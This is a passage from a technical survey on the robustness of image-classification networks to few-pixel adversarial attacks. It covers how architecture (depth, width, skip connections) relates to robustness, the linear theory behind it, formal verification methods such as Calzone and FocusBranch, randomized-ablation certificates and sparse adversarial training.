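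The training recipe could also explain the difference. The same experiments include a second ResNet-50, which Eric Wong and colleagues adversarially trained in a different way. Under the combined attacks it scores 14.8%, 6.1% and 2.9% at the three budgets, close to the other ResNet-50 and well above the ResNet-18. Two recipes are a small sample, but the gap between them (2.1 points at 20 pixels) is much smaller than the gap between the architectures.

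This is the best available evidence that a larger ResNet can resist few-pixel attacks better than a smaller one. It doesn't show that depth is the reason, because going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 adds blocks, changes their type, widens the feature maps and more than doubles the number of parameters. Comparing two networks also can't show whether the gain would continue at 101 or 152 layers.

The CIFAR-10 results in the same work show no consistent benefit from size. Among networks trained against dense L-infinity attacks, two with 18 layers still classify 3.8% and 4.2% of images correctly under the combined attacks at 20 pixels, and two much wider WRN-28-10 networks score 2.9% and 2.6%. Among those trained against dense L2 attacks, two 18-layer networks score 6.4% and 3.9%, and two WRN-28-10 networks score 6.2% and 11.1%. The last two differ by 4.9 points despite sharing an architecture.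 Several groups trained these networks using different recipes, and most of the scores are close to zero.

In *On Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ben Daya, Shafiee and colleagues also found no link between a network's size and its robustness to one-pixel attacks. They attacked 11 CIFAR-10 networks from six designs, using 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 20.1% of images for a LeNet-5 with 0.09 million parameters and on about 48% for a SqueezeNet with 0.73 million, although their clean accuracies were almost equal (79.6% and 80.4%). The most robust network was an AlexNet with 4.25 million parameters, while a VGG-16 with 33.6 million was among the most vulnerable.

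These networks were poorly trained by later standards. Changing only the random starting weights raised LeNet-5's clean accuracy from 64.3% to 79.6%. The LeNet-5 result is also surprising because Kotyan and Vargas measured attack success rates of 58% and 61% on a LeNet. The results may differ because requiring 11 networks to agree on an image removes many images that the weakest networks would classify by only a narrow margin. This may exaggerate the robustness of the weakest networks most.

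### Random pixel changes on MNIST

Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, tested a true depth series with a limit on the number of changed pixels. But they chose the pixels at random instead of searching for harmful ones, so the experiment measures resistance to noise.

They trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on MNIST digits, which they enlarged from 28×28 to 56×56 pixels. They inverted between 10 and 200 of the original pixels, up to about a quarter of the image. In one test the pixels could lie anywhere. In the other three, they darkened digit pixels, brightened background pixels, or inverted pixels along the digit's edge. They stopped training each network once it reached 99% validation accuracy, which nearly removes clean accuracy as a confound but lets the length of training vary.

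In the edge test, each deeper network did better than the last. In the other three tests, the 34-layer network performed poorly under the first 50 changes and the 50-layer network performed well, but 101 layers brought no clear further gain. Cheng and Hu interpret this as a threshold in depth, with smaller gains beyond it. However, going from 34 to 50 layers changes a ResNet's block type without adding blocks, while going from 50 to 101 only adds blocks. The apparent threshold may therefore come from the bottleneck blocks or the wider feature maps.

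Whatever its cause, this pattern may not apply to an attacker, who can search for harmful pixels that random changes seldom hit.

### Dense attacks on twelve networks

The remaining depth and width evidence is indirect, because it comes from dense attacks or from attacks without a pixel budget. The broadest depth study is that of Juraev and colleagues, who attacked five ResNets, four VGGs and three DenseNets. Their ImageNet test used 1,000 images, one from each class, that every network classified correctly. They repeated each experiment ten times with four black-box attacks:

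- **SimBA** adds or subtracts a fixed step along one random direction at a time, and keeps the step if it helps.
- **Boundary Attack** starts from a misclassified image and moves at random towards the original, staying misclassified.
- **HopSkipJump** does the same but estimates a good direction from the predicted labels.
- **MGAAttack** evolves a population of perturbations. It could change each value by at most 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, with up to 1,000 queries.

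For the first three attacks, they measured how much noise a successful attack added, using one minus the structural similarity index, which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Within each family, the noise rose with the number of layers, though less clearly for VGG, whose versions are close in depth. On one airship image, HopSkipJump added 8.4% noise to fool ResNet-18, 16.3% to fool ResNet-50 and 28.6% to fool ResNet-152. MGAAttack succeeded less often on deeper networks and needed more queries.

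The shared images make the comparison fairer, but the noise figures are only upper bounds on the minimum noise needed to fool each network. HopSkipJump stopped after 20 iterations and Boundary Attack after 1,000. If these searches progress more slowly on a deep network, they will stop at a noisier image even when a less noisy one would also fool it. Juraev and colleagues also report attack time, but this is a poor measure of robustness because one query to ResNet-152 takes about six times as much computation as one to ResNet-18.

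Higher clean accuracy could also explain the ImageNet trend, because a more accurate network may have larger margins even on images that all the networks classify correctly. The CIFAR-10 results count against this explanation, because Juraev and colleagues report the same depth trend there even though the ResNets' accuracies are within 0.7 points of one another and ResNet-152 has the lowest. The trend did not hold on CIFAR-100, and they suggest the networks' lower accuracy there may be responsible.

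*Depth, Breadth, and Complexity* (Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary version of the study, included a white-box PGD attack, which also succeeded less often as layers increased. However, a strong dense attack normally reduces the accuracy of networks with standard training to about zero, leaving no differences to compare. In *How many perturbations break this model?*, for example, 20 steps of an L2 attack reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy. A visible trend across such networks suggests that the perturbation limit was small or the attack stopped early, in which case the trend could disappear under a stronger attack.

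Across families, the number of parameters did not predict how much noise the attacks needed. These are the average noise levels on ImageNet for seven of the networks:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| Inception-v3 | 27.2 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
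| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Under HopSkipJump, it takes more than three times as much noise to fool GoogLeNet as VGG-19, even though GoogLeNet has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Under SimBA the ratio is only 1.3, so the apparent importance of the family depends on the attack here too. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the noise required varies greatly between images for each network.

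An earlier benchmark of 18 ImageNet networks, by Dong Su and colleagues (2018), supports this. (This is not the Su of the one-pixel attack.) Within a family, they found that extra depth slightly improved robustness to L-infinity attacks. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites the benchmark for the claim that architecture matters more than size for robustness.

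The effect of depth may also depend on the data. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares MNIST digits with records of network traffic and finds fundamental differences in how depth affects robustness.

### Depth and width under adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks avoid the floor effect under dense attacks, so researchers can compare many architectures at the usual perturbation limits. Early experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues suggested that larger networks become more robust with this training. Later work with many more configurations found a more complicated relation between size and robustness.

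*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports on three-stage residual networks for CIFAR-10, with 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width. The combinations vary the number of blocks or channels in each stage separately. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. Networks with equal computation differed considerably in robustness, depending on how the blocks or channels were distributed among the stages.

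*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varies one stage of the WideResNet WRN-34-10 at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness to a 20-step PGD attack. Narrowing the last stage improved robustness, although cutting its widening factor from 4 to 2 reduced it. Removing layers had broadly the same effect as removing channels. Extra width can therefore reduce robustness, at least in the last stage, which holds most of a WideResNet's parameters.

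The effects are also mixed in theory. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robustness in deep learning* that width improves robustness in some settings and reduces it in others, and that the effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialised.

These results limit what an ordinary depth series can show. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, 30 of the 34 extra blocks go into the third of four stages, and a gain or loss in robustness might not appear if the same blocks were added to other stages. Width has the same problem, because widening the first stage and widening the last can have opposite effects.

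In few-pixel attacks, the early stages could also matter because they process a single changed pixel before its effect has spread over much of the feature map. None of these experiments tested that.

### Batch normalisation, skip connections and the first layer

Changing one component at a time would be more informative than changing total size. Batch normalisation is a good candidate because VGG exists with and without it. During training, it scales each channel using statistics from the current batch of images. In a finished network the scaling is fixed, and merging it into the weights of the neighbouring convolution doesn't change any output. A VGG with batch normalisation and one without can therefore compute the same functions, so any difference in robustness must come from the weights that training finds.

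*Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares VGGs of 11 to 19 layers, with and without batch normalisation, on 1,000 test images per attack. It measures success rate, attack time and structural similarity, but not the number of pixels changed. The few-pixel comparisons of VGG and ResNet-50 on ImageNet by Croce and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used only VGGs with batch normalisation, so they can't isolate the effect of batch normalisation either.

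For skip connections, the evidence comes from the random-noise experiment of Cheng and Hu. Besides the depth series, they tested VGG-19, which has no skip connections, and two versions of ResNet-50. The second version, ResNet-50V2, applies normalisation and activation before each convolution instead of after it. The table gives accuracy after the stated number of pixel changes:

| Network | 40 random pixels | 200 random pixels | 200 digit pixels darkened | 200 edge pixels inverted |
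|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.25% | 30.24% | 44.71% | 39.70% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 93.83% | 36.31% | 48.91% | 56.34% |
| VGG-19 | 93.98% | 36.33% | 74.83% | 73.19% |

Cheng and Hu suggest that skip connections may explain why the ResNets do worse than VGG-19. But ResNet-50V2 also has skip connections, and it does about as well as VGG-19 under random changes. At 40 random pixels, the order of operations inside the blocks made a difference of 12.6 points, which is VGG-19's entire lead over the first ResNet-50. VGG-19 remains well ahead of both ResNets in the darkening and edge tests, where skip connections are one of many possible causes.

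In this result, VGG-19 resists random pixel changes better than ResNet-50, but Pomponi and colleagues, Césaire and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues mostly found VGGs easier to fool than ResNets when an attack searched for the pixels. The image sets also differ, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, resistance to random pixel changes is a doubtful guide to resistance against chosen ones. No few-pixel study seems to have compared two networks that differ only in their skip connections, although He and colleagues' original design makes such a pair easy to build.

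The width of the first layer has received even less attention. AllConv and Network in Network have different first-layer widths, but they also differ in filter size, pooling and dropout. A useful experiment would change only the number of filters in the first layer and retrain the network several times.

### When a dense-attack trend would carry over

Even if deeper networks resist dense attacks better, they would also resist few-pixel attacks better only if depth reduced the harm from changing the few most sensitive pixels, relative to the margin. Reducing the average sensitivity over the whole image is not enough.

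In an invented example, two networks each classify a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels with a margin of 1.0, and the effects of changing individual pixels add together. A dense attack can change every pixel by 0.03, and a few-pixel attack can change five pixels by 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of margin per unit of change | 0.02 at every pixel | 0.30 at 10 pixels, 0.01 at the other 1,014 |
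| Loss of margin, dense attack | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Loss of margin, five pixels | 0.10 | 1.50 |

Network B is more robust than A to the dense attack, but changing five pixels fools it. If adding layers turned a network like A into one like B, robustness to the dense attack would improve while few-pixel robustness fell sharply.

Real networks vary in how unevenly sensitivity is spread across pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures this during a 50-pixel search using the kurtosis of the pixels' predicted effects, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. It was 55 for a standard ResNet-50, 303 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, and 410 for their ResNet-18. But on the ResNet-18, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, and it actually raised the margin by 0.020. Even an exact account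 of small changes would therefore not settle whether a trend carries over.

Depth doesn't automatically dilute a single-pixel change either. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced such changes through the layers of a network. Even in a very deep ResNet, the change easily reached the last layer, spreading from a local disturbance to a global one. Its size came close to the largest values in the original feature maps. The 2019 preprint reports that 318 of 1,000 one-pixel attacks on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 succeeded.

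The ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues provide one piece of evidence that robustness carries over between dense and few-pixel attacks. *How many perturbations break this model?* reports robust accuracies of 39.5% for the ResNet-18 and 53.4% for the ResNet-50 under a dense L2 attack, so the larger network is more robust to both kinds of attack.

Other comparisons also suggest that robustness to dense attacks and robustness to few-pixel attacks are only loosely connected. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that after a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained with dense L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the median share of pixels that SparseFool had to change rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. The gain is real, but SparseFool is a weak attack, and 25 pixels are still a tiny part of the image. Kotyan and Vargas's seven networks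 also ranked differently under few-pixel and dense attacks.

The contrast is sharper among the ImageNet ResNets, where an adversarially trained ResNet-18 far outperforms a standard ResNet-50 under a dense attack but has little or no advantage under few-pixel attacks. In *How many perturbations break this model?*, the ResNet-18 scores 39.5% under the dense L2 attack and the ResNet-50 scores 0%. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a standard ResNet-50 keeps 15.0% of images under the combined attacks with 20 changed pixels, and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps 9.5%. Most of that lead comes from the ResNet-50's higher clean accuracy. At 50 pixels, the ResNet-18 is slightly ahead, with 3.2% against 2.0%.

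## Theory and formal verification of few-pixel robustness

Theory can explain why robustness to dense attacks can differ from robustness to few-pixel attacks, and formal verification can measure few-pixel robustness without using an attack. Both start from the linear classifier, where an exact formula gives the effect of either attack.

### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes whose margin on a greyscale image x is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel. A dense attack that shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by

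ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A few-pixel attack depends instead on individual pixels. Let cᵢ be the most that changing pixel i alone can lower the margin. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel with a positive weight lowers the margin most when it is set to black, so cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. A pixel with a negative weight lowers it most when set to white, so cᵢ = |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). An attacker who can change k pixels picks those with the largest cᵢ and lowers the margin by their sum. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends this formula to colour images by summing each pixel's contributions over its three channels.

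Suppose that one weight vector has 100 weights of 0.1, and another has one weight of 1 and 90 weights of 0.1. The absolute weights add up to 10 in both. Let the margin be 0.5 and let the attacker change any chosen pixel by up to 1:

| | 100 equal weights | One large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost to a dense attack with ε = 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dense attack that reduces the margin to zero | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.05 |
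| L2 norm that reduces the margin to zero | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Margin lost to one changed pixel | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Pixels needed to make the margin negative | 6 | 1 |

The two classifiers are equally robust to L-infinity attacks and differ only slightly under L2 attacks. Under a one-pixel attack, one classifier keeps most of its margin and the other gives a wrong answer. Doubling all the weights would also double the margin without changing the number of pixels an attack must change, so only the pixels' contributions relative to the margin matter.

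### One changed pixel inside a network

In a convolutional network, a pixel's contribution depends on how the layers transform a change to that pixel. A 3×3 filter with stride 1 carries the change to 9 output positions, while a 7×7 filter with stride 2 carries it to 3 or 4 positions along each axis, for a total of 9, 12 or 16.

The larger first filter does not guarantee a larger spread later on. The table follows one pixel of a 224×224 image through the early layers of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50:

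| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 9 of 50,176 positions | up to 16 of 12,544 |
| Once pooling has reduced the map to 56×56 | 16 of 3,136 | up to 9 of 3,136 |

VGG-16 has applied four convolutions by the second row and ResNet-50 only one, which is why the order reverses.

Each additional 3×3 layer at stride 1 widens the affected square by two positions, and each halving of the map makes those two positions a larger share of it. In the 20-layer ResNet that He and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10, changing a pixel in the middle of the image can affect every position by the end of the second of three stages, and changing even a corner pixel can do so by the end of the third. The 56-layer and 110-layer versions therefore cannot spread a change any further across the final map. If they differ in robustness, the reason must be the strength of the change rather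 than how far it spreads.

The strength of the change is less predictable. If every filter averaged its nine inputs, the centre of the affected square would receive 1/9 of the original change after two layers, and each corner would receive 1/81. Learned filters can weaken a change much more than this, or amplify it.

Max-pooling can block a small change to one value but pass on much of a large one, while average pooling over four values always passes on a quarter of the change. Consider a window that holds 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If an attack raises the 0.1 to 0.9, the maximum stays at 1.0 and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the attack instead raises the 0.1 to 2.1, the maximum rises by 1.1 and the average by 0.5.

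A ResNet averages each channel over all positions near its output, which has a similar effect. Averaging a 7×7 map shrinks a change at one position to 1/49 of its size, but doesn't shrink a change that has spread over the whole map. The fully connected layers of a VGG have separate weights for each position, so a single position can still have a large effect.

A block with a skip connection outputs y = F(x) + x, so if its input changes by d, its output changes by d plus the change in F(x). If F passes on at most a tenth of any change, and we ignore the activation after the sum, then at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the change remains after ten blocks, and it can grow by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6. Without the skip connections, at most one ten-billionth would remain. But the plain network would also shrink the differences between a cat and a truck by the same factor, and with them the margin,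 so this arithmetic alone doesn't show that skip connections make a network easier to fool.

### Propagation maps

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* traces the changes that actual attacks cause through the layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each convolutional layer, Vargas and Su subtracted the attacked image's feature map from the original's, then took either the largest or the average difference across channels at each position. They call the result a propagation map.

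In one successful attack, the pixel change strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Across the layers, the largest differences rose and fell repeatedly, while the average difference stayed roughly constant. The differences were concentrated in a few places.

The failed attacks are more informative. In one, the change had almost disappeared by the last layer. In another, the change at the last layer was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the class stayed the same. In a third, a similarly strong change lowered confidence only from 100% to 99%. On average, the differences in each layer were very similar for successful and failed attacks. Successful attacks differed mainly in position, tending to lie nearer the centre of the image.

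A strong disturbance in the last layer is thus not enough to fool a network. As in the linear case, the disturbance must also lower the correct class's score relative to another class's, and the maps do not measure direction. The published formulas also subtract the maps without taking absolute values, so increases and decreases can cancel in the average. Because Vargas and Su mapped only a ResNet, the maps cannot show whether changes spread differently in other architecture families.

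They did compare two families in a test of location. After attacking 5,000 images, they took each successful change and applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, and separately to a random pixel:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Success when moved to a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Success when moved to a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

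The last two rows cover only images on which the original attack succeeded. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed a unit, rather than individual pixels. This is plausible because moving a changed pixel by one place moves its effect on a stride-1 convolutional layer by one place, and later layers often respond similarly to both positions. Still, about two thirds of the moved changes failed, so the exact position matters too. The neighbouring-pixel rates were almost equal for the two networks, which suggests that both designs share this local vulnerability.

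### Limits that hold for any architecture

The theorems that deal directly with few-pixel attacks concern much simpler data than photographs. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, from 2022, sets out the standard model. An example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability, and its values are

x = yμ + z,

where μ is a fixed pattern and z is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate. Without an attack, the best classifier is linear and weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its noise variance.

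That classifier is extremely fragile if the attacker can change a coordinate by any amount. Suppose the products of weights and values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 2.2. Changing the 0.6 to −100 makes the sum −98.4 and flips the answer. A truncated sum drops the k largest and the k smallest products before adding. With k = 1, the truncated sum is 1.7 before the attack and 1.1 after it, so the answer does not change.

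Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, built a classifier called FilTrun on this idea. It selects the coordinates that are hardest to exploit, then computes a truncated sum. They prove that when the noise is independent across coordinates, its error under attack approaches the lowest possible error as the number of coordinates grows. When the noise is correlated, their upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible error don't match. The proof of optimality therefore doesn't cover photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) proves a similar near-optimality result for truncation combined with adversarial training.

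These results suggest a design principle, truncating extreme inputs, that ordinary convolutional networks don't follow. A convolution adds up all its inputs, however extreme, and max-pooling keeps the largest value in the window, which truncation would discard. Delgosha and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks as an open problem.

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the theory beyond Gaussian noise and proves a limit on every possible classifier. The proof uses an attacker who makes the two classes look almost the same. For example, in the Gaussian model, suppose an image has 1,024 independent pixels, each with a mean of +0.0625 in one class and −0.0625 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up all the pixels identifies the class 97.7% of the time. But the two distributions of any single pixel overlap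 by about 95%. An attacker can therefore change about 5% of the pixels (51 on average) to turn a sample of one class into a typical sample of the other, and no architecture can then do better than chance.

With 50,176 pixels and the same clean accuracy, the attacker would need about 357 changes, a larger number but only 0.7% of the image. Attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks show the same pattern. The agreement is only qualitative, because a person can still recognise a photograph after 51 of its pixels have changed. Photographs contain much more structure than this model does, and the limit does not measure how much of that structure a particular network uses.

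### Width, depth and initialisation

Theorems about width and depth also exist, but they do not involve a pixel budget. Zhu and colleagues show that extra width reduces average robustness in under-parameterised networks, which have too few parameters for the data, and improves it in over-parameterised ones.

The theorems on depth cover lazy training, in which the weights change so little that the network is almost a linear function of them. In this regime, depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation but reduces it under He initialisation or the scaling used in neural tangent kernel theory.

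LeCun initialisation gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance of 1/n, and He initialisation gives them a variance of 2/n. The activation function sets negative values to zero, which removes about half of the signal's mean square. He initialisation compensates for this loss, while under LeCun initialisation the signal shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 over 20 layers. The effect of a perturbation shrinks with it, which may partly explain why depth appears to help. But the margin shrinks as well, and in the linear example, scaling both together left every pixel count unchanged.

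The theorem predicts that depth reduces robustness under He initialisation, which deep ResNets usually use, but deeper ResNets resisted dense attacks better in Juraev and colleagues' experiments. The two results need not conflict, because the theorem's assumption of lazy training does not hold in practice. Neither result shows how depth affects few-pixel robustness, because neither measures or bounds the largest single-pixel contributions.

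### Proving that no pixel change works

A verifier tries to prove that no permitted change alters the network's classification of a given image. Proofs against dense attacks help little against few-pixel attacks. Changing k colour pixels can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of √(3k), so a proof that covers L2 perturbations up to R covers arbitrary changes to only R²/3 pixels. This is 1/12 of a pixel at the customary CIFAR-10 limit of R = 0.5.

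Most verifiers rely on bound propagation. They compute a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, layer by layer, replacing each activation function with straight lines above and below it. If the final lower bound on the margin is positive, the image is robust. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example in which a unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ from the inputs −0.3, 0 and 0.65, each of which may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The unit's value is 3.95, and changing the three inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, it is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In their small example network, this tighter bound proves that the output stays above zero, while the bound for three changes does not.

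This calculation is exact for one unit but not for a whole network, because it picks the worst pixels separately for each unit. With a 3×3 filter at stride 1, one changed pixel can affect at most 9 of the 784 positions in the first feature map of an MNIST digit. But the separate bounds allow all 784 positions to be affected at once, as if the same pixel lay under all of them. This problem is smaller for fully connected layers because one pixel does reach all their units.

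### Covering designs

The alternative is to check groups of pixels one at a time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five, far too many to check individually. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents Calzone, a verifier that checks larger sets instead. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can fool the network, then no change to any five of those 50 can either.

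Calzone therefore needs a collection of larger sets that together contain every possible set of k pixels, which mathematicians call a covering design. For seven pixels and k = 2, there are 21 pairs, but seven sets of three are enough:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

For two-pixel attacks, a covering is a collection of pixel sets in which every pair of pixels appears together in at least one set. For five-pixel attacks on an MNIST image, every group of five pixels must appear together, and counting shows that this takes at least 1.15 million sets of 50 pixels, or at least 32,000 sets of 100. Larger sets mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail, because with sets of 100 the verifier must allow for 100 changed pixels at once.

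The procedure has four steps:

1. Test random sets of different sizes to estimate how often each size passes and how long a check takes.
2. Choose the set sizes with the lowest expected total time, and build the covering.
3. Check each set with an ordinary verifier that lets all of its pixels change freely. Split any set that fails into a covering of smaller sets.
4. If a set of exactly k pixels still fails, solve it exactly with mixed-integer programming, which either finds a harmful change or proves that there is none.

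Calzone could check robustness to attacks on up to five pixels, usually within a few minutes and in the hardest cases within a few hours. Mixed-integer programming alone did not scale even to three pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, CoVerD, which allows sets of different sizes within one covering and chooses between coverings by predicting their sizes. CoVerD may still call its underlying verifier a million times for one image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later added their few-pixel bounds to it, so that each check allows only k changes within the set. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

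*FocusBranch* generalises the method by also considering cases in which only some of the changed pixels lie in a chosen set. If changing a few fixed pixels along with any others is provably harmless, the verifier can skip every larger combination that contains those few. This works well on fully connected networks but rarely on convolutional ones, because a convolutional unit depends on few pixels and even one freely placed change can fall on a pixel that matters to it. Without parallel computation, *FocusBranch* was 5.5 times as fast as the improved CoVerD on fully connected networks and only 1.1 times as fast on convolutional ones.

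Even so, verification remains limited to small networks. On convolutional networks with 3,604 or 4,504 units, *FocusBranch* settled 85.9% of the open cases at five pixels, in an average of 151 seconds on four H100 graphics processors. On the largest network, which had 34,688 units, *FocusBranch* tested ten MNIST digits at three pixels, and each successful proof took an average of 793 seconds. Verifying a small CIFAR-10 network was also feasible only at three pixels, partly because three colour pixels contain nine values. No verifier in these studies handled a VGG or a ResNet.

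### Exact comparisons, and failures to certify

For small networks, verification avoids the search error of attacks. The table combines the exact one-pixel results of *FocusBranch* with those that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took from Calzone. Both sets of results cover 100 images per network, and the counts of correctly classified images match. The networks had been adversarially trained with dense attacks. A range means that some images had neither a proof nor a known successful attack, so the true number lies within it.

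| Benchmark and units | Correct | Robust to 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3,604 | 94 | 93 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
| MNIST, 4,504 | 99 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 72–76 | 41–68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3,604 | 83 | 75 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 | 18–45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4,504 | 86 | 83 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

With one pixel, an attacker could fool the larger network on five MNIST images and the smaller one on one. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, the attacker could fool the larger network on three images and the smaller one on eight. With three pixels, the results as a share of correctly classified images are almost equal for the two sizes, at 90.9% and 89.4% on MNIST and 79.1% and 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST. These exact results show no consistent benefit from the additional units, though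 the size difference is small and each row describes a single trained network.

The last column shows how verification results can mislead. At six pixels, *FocusBranch* proved robustness for 18 images on the smaller Fashion-MNIST network and only 4 on the larger one. But 43 images on the larger network remain undecided, so the larger network could be more robust. A proof may fail only because the bounds were too loose or the time ran out.

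Bound propagation without any covering is the clearest example. With one changed pixel, it certified 57 MNIST images on the 3,604-unit network in the table, 43 on the 4,504-unit network and none on the 34,688-unit network. The exact numbers of robust images were 93, 94 and 94. The bounds became looser as the networks grew while robustness barely changed, so certificates alone would wrongly suggest that larger networks are much less robust. The same method certified 94 of 97 robust images on a fully connected network, so it would also make convolution look harmful.

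A positive result can also be wrong if the software has a bug. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used bound-propagation library, certified some images for which successful attacks were already known. The mathematics was sound, but the library's few-pixel code assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take inputs on a different scale.

### Certifying by vote

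Larger networks need a different approach. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, show a classifier many copies of an image in which all but a few random pixels are hidden, and let its answers vote. An attacker who changes k pixels can influence only those copies that reveal at least one of them. If each copy reveals h of the image's d pixels, the share of affected copies is

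Δ = 1 − C(d − k, h) / C(d, h),

where C(d, h) is the number of ways to choose h pixels out of d. The attack can take at most a share Δ of the votes away from the winning class and give them to another. The result is therefore safe whenever the winning share exceeds ½ + Δ.

For example, suppose each copy of an MNIST digit reveals 45 of its 784 pixels. Eight changed pixels then affect 37.8% of the copies, so a class that wins more than 87.8% of the votes is safe. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11 pixels with these settings. Revealing fewer pixels would raise that limit but make the individual answers less accurate. In practice, the vote shares come from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

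Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for a concurrent method that added random noise. Against actual attacks on MNIST, their classifier withstood a median of 31 changed pixels, with a loss of about 2.3% in clean accuracy. A certificate is a lower limit on robustness, so a successful attack may need to change many more pixels than the certified number.

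The guarantee depends only on the votes, so it works with a classifier of any architecture and size. But it applies to the voting system, not to the same network applied to the whole image. If a ResNet obtained larger certificates than a VGG under this scheme, that would show the ResNet recognises objects better from a few scattered pixels, but it could still be easier to fool than the VGG when given the whole image.

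## The effect of training on few-pixel robustness

A network's robustness to an attack depends on both its architecture and the weights it learns in training. A comparison of two trained networks is therefore evidence about their architectures only if other training recipes would have given similar results. Results against few-pixel attacks often change with the recipe. When an attack changes 20 pixels, the measured accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet can range from 0% to more than 60%, depending on how it was trained.

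### Training on attacked images

Standard training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training attacks each image first and then reduces the loss on the result. Against few-pixel attacks, it tries to solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k ].

The inner maximum is the attack, so training has to attack every batch of images, and ten thousand steps per batch would take far too long. In their method, sAT, Zhong and Liu run at most 20 steps of Sparse-PGD and stop attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. For each batch, they choose at random between the attack's projected and unprojected gradients. Sparse-RS would not work as a substitute because random search finds few successful perturbations in 20 queries.

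Their second method, sTRADES, uses the same attack with a different loss, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the name TRADES:

loss on x + 6 · KL(prediction on x, prediction on x + δ).

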